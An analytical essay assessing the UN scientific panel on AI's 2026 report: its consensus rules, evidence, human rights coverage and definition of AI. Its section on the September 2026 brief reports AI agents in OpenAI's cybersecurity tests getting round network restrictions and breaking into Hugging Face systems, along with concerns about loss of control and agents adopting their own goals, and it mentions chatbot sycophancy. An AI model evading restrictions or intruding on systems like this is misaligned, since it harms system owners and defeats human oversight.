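Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to reach consensus, "you build toward the center", so governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Her description would be exactly right if every member had to accept every sentence, but the panel used a looser rule. Bengio said that agreement sometimes meant writing about matters on which there was "a sufficient majority". Suppose ten of the 40 members put the chance of a serious accident with AI in the next five years at 40%, twenty put it at 20%, and ten put it at 5%. All 40 could agree only that the chance is at least 5%, but thirty could agree on "at least 20%" if the other ten let it pass. The published figure would then be a floor for most members and well above what the other ten believe.

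The printed report's rule is "broad consensus", which the members say doesn't require anyone to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". They don't say how many members must agree before a sentence goes in, or what happens to a claim that half of them accept.

In Madrid the members agreed on a way to dissent. At the end of drafting, each member could read the whole text and give a go or a no-go. Any disagreement would appear at the end of the report, but no single member could block publication. Nobody used the option to dissent.

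That is weak evidence that everybody agreed. A member who doubted two paragraphs out of several hundred had little reason to publicly disagree with a report they mostly supported. Dissent would also have been awkward in a group whose members, as Ressa put it, had started as strangers and were coming out as friends. Letting members footnote particular sentences, as the International AI Safety Report does, would make it easier to dissent.

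The resolution called for a scientific panel, and its members describe their task as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The disagreements in the report are between outside studies, and the section on the economy presents them best. Low estimates suggest that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while middle estimates suggest that output will be 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The members add that experts in a large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance, which is useful for a finance minister to know.

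The members also make some claims without mentioning that experts disagree. In a box on elections, they describe faked audio and disputed online campaigns, and note that some experts attribute recent cases to AI while others contest this. Fifteen pages earlier, however, they state without qualification that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) have heavily influenced elections. They also write that weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but don't mention that experts differ widely on whether people could lose control of AI, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report had explained. The list of evidence gaps at the end includes productivity, jobs and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

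Tucker and colleagues, AI policy researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, called the result "a smoothed broad consensus". They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, including its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views. They also want it to provide summaries of its meetings, set out competing positions side by side, and use calibrated terms for confidence. The panel could adopt calibrated terms quickly, since the climate and biodiversity panels have tested them for years.

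### Medical translation in Tigrinya

A short box about Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, is the clearest case of the panel combining different kinds of knowledge. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". Because of another translation error, patients who received intravenous antibiotics were told they had been given insecticides. The members took these examples from a 2025 study by Nigatu and colleagues.

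A computer scientist can measure how closely a translation matches a reference text, but an average score treats a wrong preposition and a wrong drug as similar errors. It takes someone who reads Tigrinya to notice the insecticide, and someone with medical knowledge to say which mistakes could kill. Two of the panel's members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai, had co-written studies on neglected languages that the report cites. The members conclude that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless people have adapted, limited and tested it for the language and culture concerned. That conclusion required technical, linguistic and medical knowledge, and it is specific enough for a health ministry to act on.

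The box leaves some of a ministry's questions unanswered. It gives three errors but no error rate. In a clinic where no nurse speaks Tigrinya, officials would want to compare the translation software with the alternative, which may be gestures or a patient's child interpreting. The members also do not discuss who is liable for a mistranslation, or whether a patient who reads one has validly consented to treatment. A health lawyer would probably have asked about both.

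The box is also in the section on culture. The section on health mentions a Rwandan application that health workers liked, which translates to and from Kinyarwanda, but doesn't refer readers to the Tigrinya errors eleven pages later. With more time, the shared drafts and the editorial group would probably have prevented this.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also applies the same knowledge to security. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Engineers who test a model only in English, against bank card fraud, would miss it.

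### Human rights with few lawyers

Ressa said human rights cut across the whole report, and each of its two main parts has a section on them. The members explain how AI systems' need for data threatens privacy, how biased systems discriminate, and how people lose access to justice when nobody can explain an automated decision. They estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Children get far more attention than any other group, which may well be partly due to the panel's specialist in children's rights.

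Legal research contributed at least one practical idea, a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights. Researchers analysed more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, found that human rights considerations guided them, and based the method on the results. A company could use it before releasing a system instead of waiting for a regulator's decision.

Other parts of the report contain little legal analysis. The members give discrimination a few sentences and note that it is illegal in most jurisdictions. But whether a difference in treatment is illegal often depends on who uses the system and why, as the argument over the European code of practice showed. The members also list many rights that AI affects but seldom specify who has which duties to whom. States have duties under the treaties they have ratified, for instance, while a company's responsibilities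 depend mostly on national law. The report therefore doesn't tell a government what it must do about a biased welfare system.

The box on elections mistakenly cites articles 8, 9 and 10 of the "European Court of Human Rights" instead of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies. Almost any human rights lawyer would have caught this small error. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel included lawyers, although the published biographies suggest one at most. The two rapporteurs from the UN's human rights office may have supplied some of the missing expertise. If so, the panel depended on UN staff, which is not ideal for a body that stresses its independence from the UN.

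### A definition without people

The report begins by defining AI, and the wording has drawn a detailed objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions:

| Definition | Where people appear |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined", and systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
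| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and the reference to design has gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives may be explicit or implicit, but systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no objectives or designers |

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks the panel's members describe AI as a "system from nowhere". They write, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning excessive flattery. Salvaggio responds that companies trained the chatbots on ratings from people who liked being agreed with, and that executives then released them. He fears that governments without their own AI researchers will adopt the panel's wording and overlook whom to hold responsible.

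The definition matters less than he suggests in one respect, because a legal definition settles which systems a law covers, and other articles assign the duties. The European definition also leaves out who sets the objectives, yet the AI Act imposes many duties on the companies that provide AI systems. The panel didn't start the trend either, since the OECD had dropped "human-defined" three years earlier.

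Salvaggio also goes too far when he writes that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report. The members write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. They call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

A statute can identify the people involved in later articles, but a report that summarises evidence has no such articles, so its choice of verbs matters more. Writing that "companies trained chatbots to please users, which made them flatter" takes a few more words but directs regulators to the companies' training. An engineer may read "learn" as a technical term for adjusting a model to data, while an official may think of how a child learns. A lawyer in the drafting group would probably have asked who set the objectives.

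Salvaggio's strongest point is about the workers who label training data and moderate content. The report barely mentions them, except to call human-labelled data a bottleneck and to list annotation among the parts of the supply chain that need more study. In June, Uganda's delegate had told the co-chairs that the Global South must be more than a "repository for raw data harvesting". People in the countries where this work is done know about it. The panel had members from several developing countries but still left this knowledge out, perhaps because those members, like the rest of the panel, were mostly computer scientists.

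### Whose evidence, whose priorities and which laws

Tucker and colleagues published their criticisms a week after the report. They objected to its evidence, its priorities and its treatment of existing law, as well as to how it smoothed over disagreement.

The members warn that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that governments see mainly the results that companies choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the members' own claims about AI's capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. For example, the box on cybersecurity relies on Anthropic's publications for its account of how the company's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The box also draws on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and did not develop Mythos. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security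 bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it started using such models.

Developers are often the only people with the evidence, so a panel that refused to use it would know much less. The panel could use this evidence and label each claim by who made the measurement. The members did this in one footnote, where they attribute chatbot user numbers to the companies and note that nobody publishes comparable totals.

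The panel also relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Ressa called it an important source, and the members adopted its idea of the evidence dilemma. Governments that read both reports are therefore not getting two independent assessments of the risks of the most advanced systems.

Tucker and colleagues also think the members gave priority to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, covered the harms of existing systems only thinly, and never explained why. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, but they do not doubt those members' integrity. The members indeed give no criteria for their choice of emphasis. The executive summary says only that the report covers some of the most pressing issues.

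The evidence on the report's emphasis is mixed. Of the eight main findings, three are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, its uneven results, and the lack of influence elsewhere. Two others concern the spread of false information and human rights. But the report gives very little space to discrimination by software that employers and welfare offices already use, and includes no case or figure, so the complaint is fair on this point.

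They also wanted the members to build on rules already in force, such as the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's binding rules on algorithms. The members mention European rules on reporting incidents but write much more about fragmentation and gaps. They acknowledge in one sentence that most of the instruments governments need already exist. Specialists in comparative law could have shown which of these instruments have worked. The members count more than 40 types of instrument and admit that evidence of their effects is thin.

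Tucker and colleagues warn that calling existing rules inadequate pushes governments towards reckless improvisation. Their example is the American order in June that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. But that order came before the report, so the report cannot have caused it.

### The brief of September 2026

The resolution also lets the panel issue thematic briefs between annual reports. In June, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel would keep up with fast changes. The first brief, published on 21 September, deals with AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got round network restrictions and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the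 breach to July, so the brief came out about two months later.

The panel saved time by publishing the brief as an "advance unedited version", so that world leaders in New York for the General Assembly could have it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that introduces the brief, the members used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR and wider research. On that page, the panel promises updated versions but names no reviewers. Two months is a reasonable time for a first assessment of an incident, but a reader can't tell whether anyone outside the panel checked the brief.

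The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes the blunter sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which Xinhua used for its headline the same day. On 3 October, the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, a public body outside the AI field, published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), which treated the brief as a warning with lessons for human rights. The panel had evidently reached readers beyond governments and technology companies.

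Tucker and colleagues at Umeå were much less pleased. They wrote on 6 October that the members had chosen a case that suited a story about uncontrollable machines and had blamed the model for the company's conduct. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do, because they gave it a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They also thought the members had sidelined legal liability, which already gives governments grounds to act without relying on a disputed theory of catastrophe.

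The members had partly anticipated this. They explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from companies' choices about training and access, which comes close to what Salvaggio had asked for in July. They also acknowledged that some experts find extinction plausible and others dismiss it, a disagreement they had left out of the preliminary report. The press release calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it goes straight on to a "more insidious and grave concern" about agents that adopt their own goals, and readers could easily take that concern as the main finding.

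The members wrote that applying liability to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay. Courts have faced versions of these questions with medicines and nuclear power, and a panel with several lawyers might have explained how the courts dealt with them. The members reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but did not recommend any.

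### Plans for 2027

The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel will have ten months between the two reports, compared with about three to write the first. It plans to consult outside scientists and publish more briefs. The July list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in legal systems and financial markets. Several of these would need lawyers or economists from the start.

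Bengio told the Assembly that more in-person meetings would be vital and asked governments to help pay for them. The members also wrote that they were ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Developing countries wanted a formal channel for such guidance in 2025 but did not get one. The members have now offered an informal one, without saying which governments' requests they would accept or how they would choose among them.
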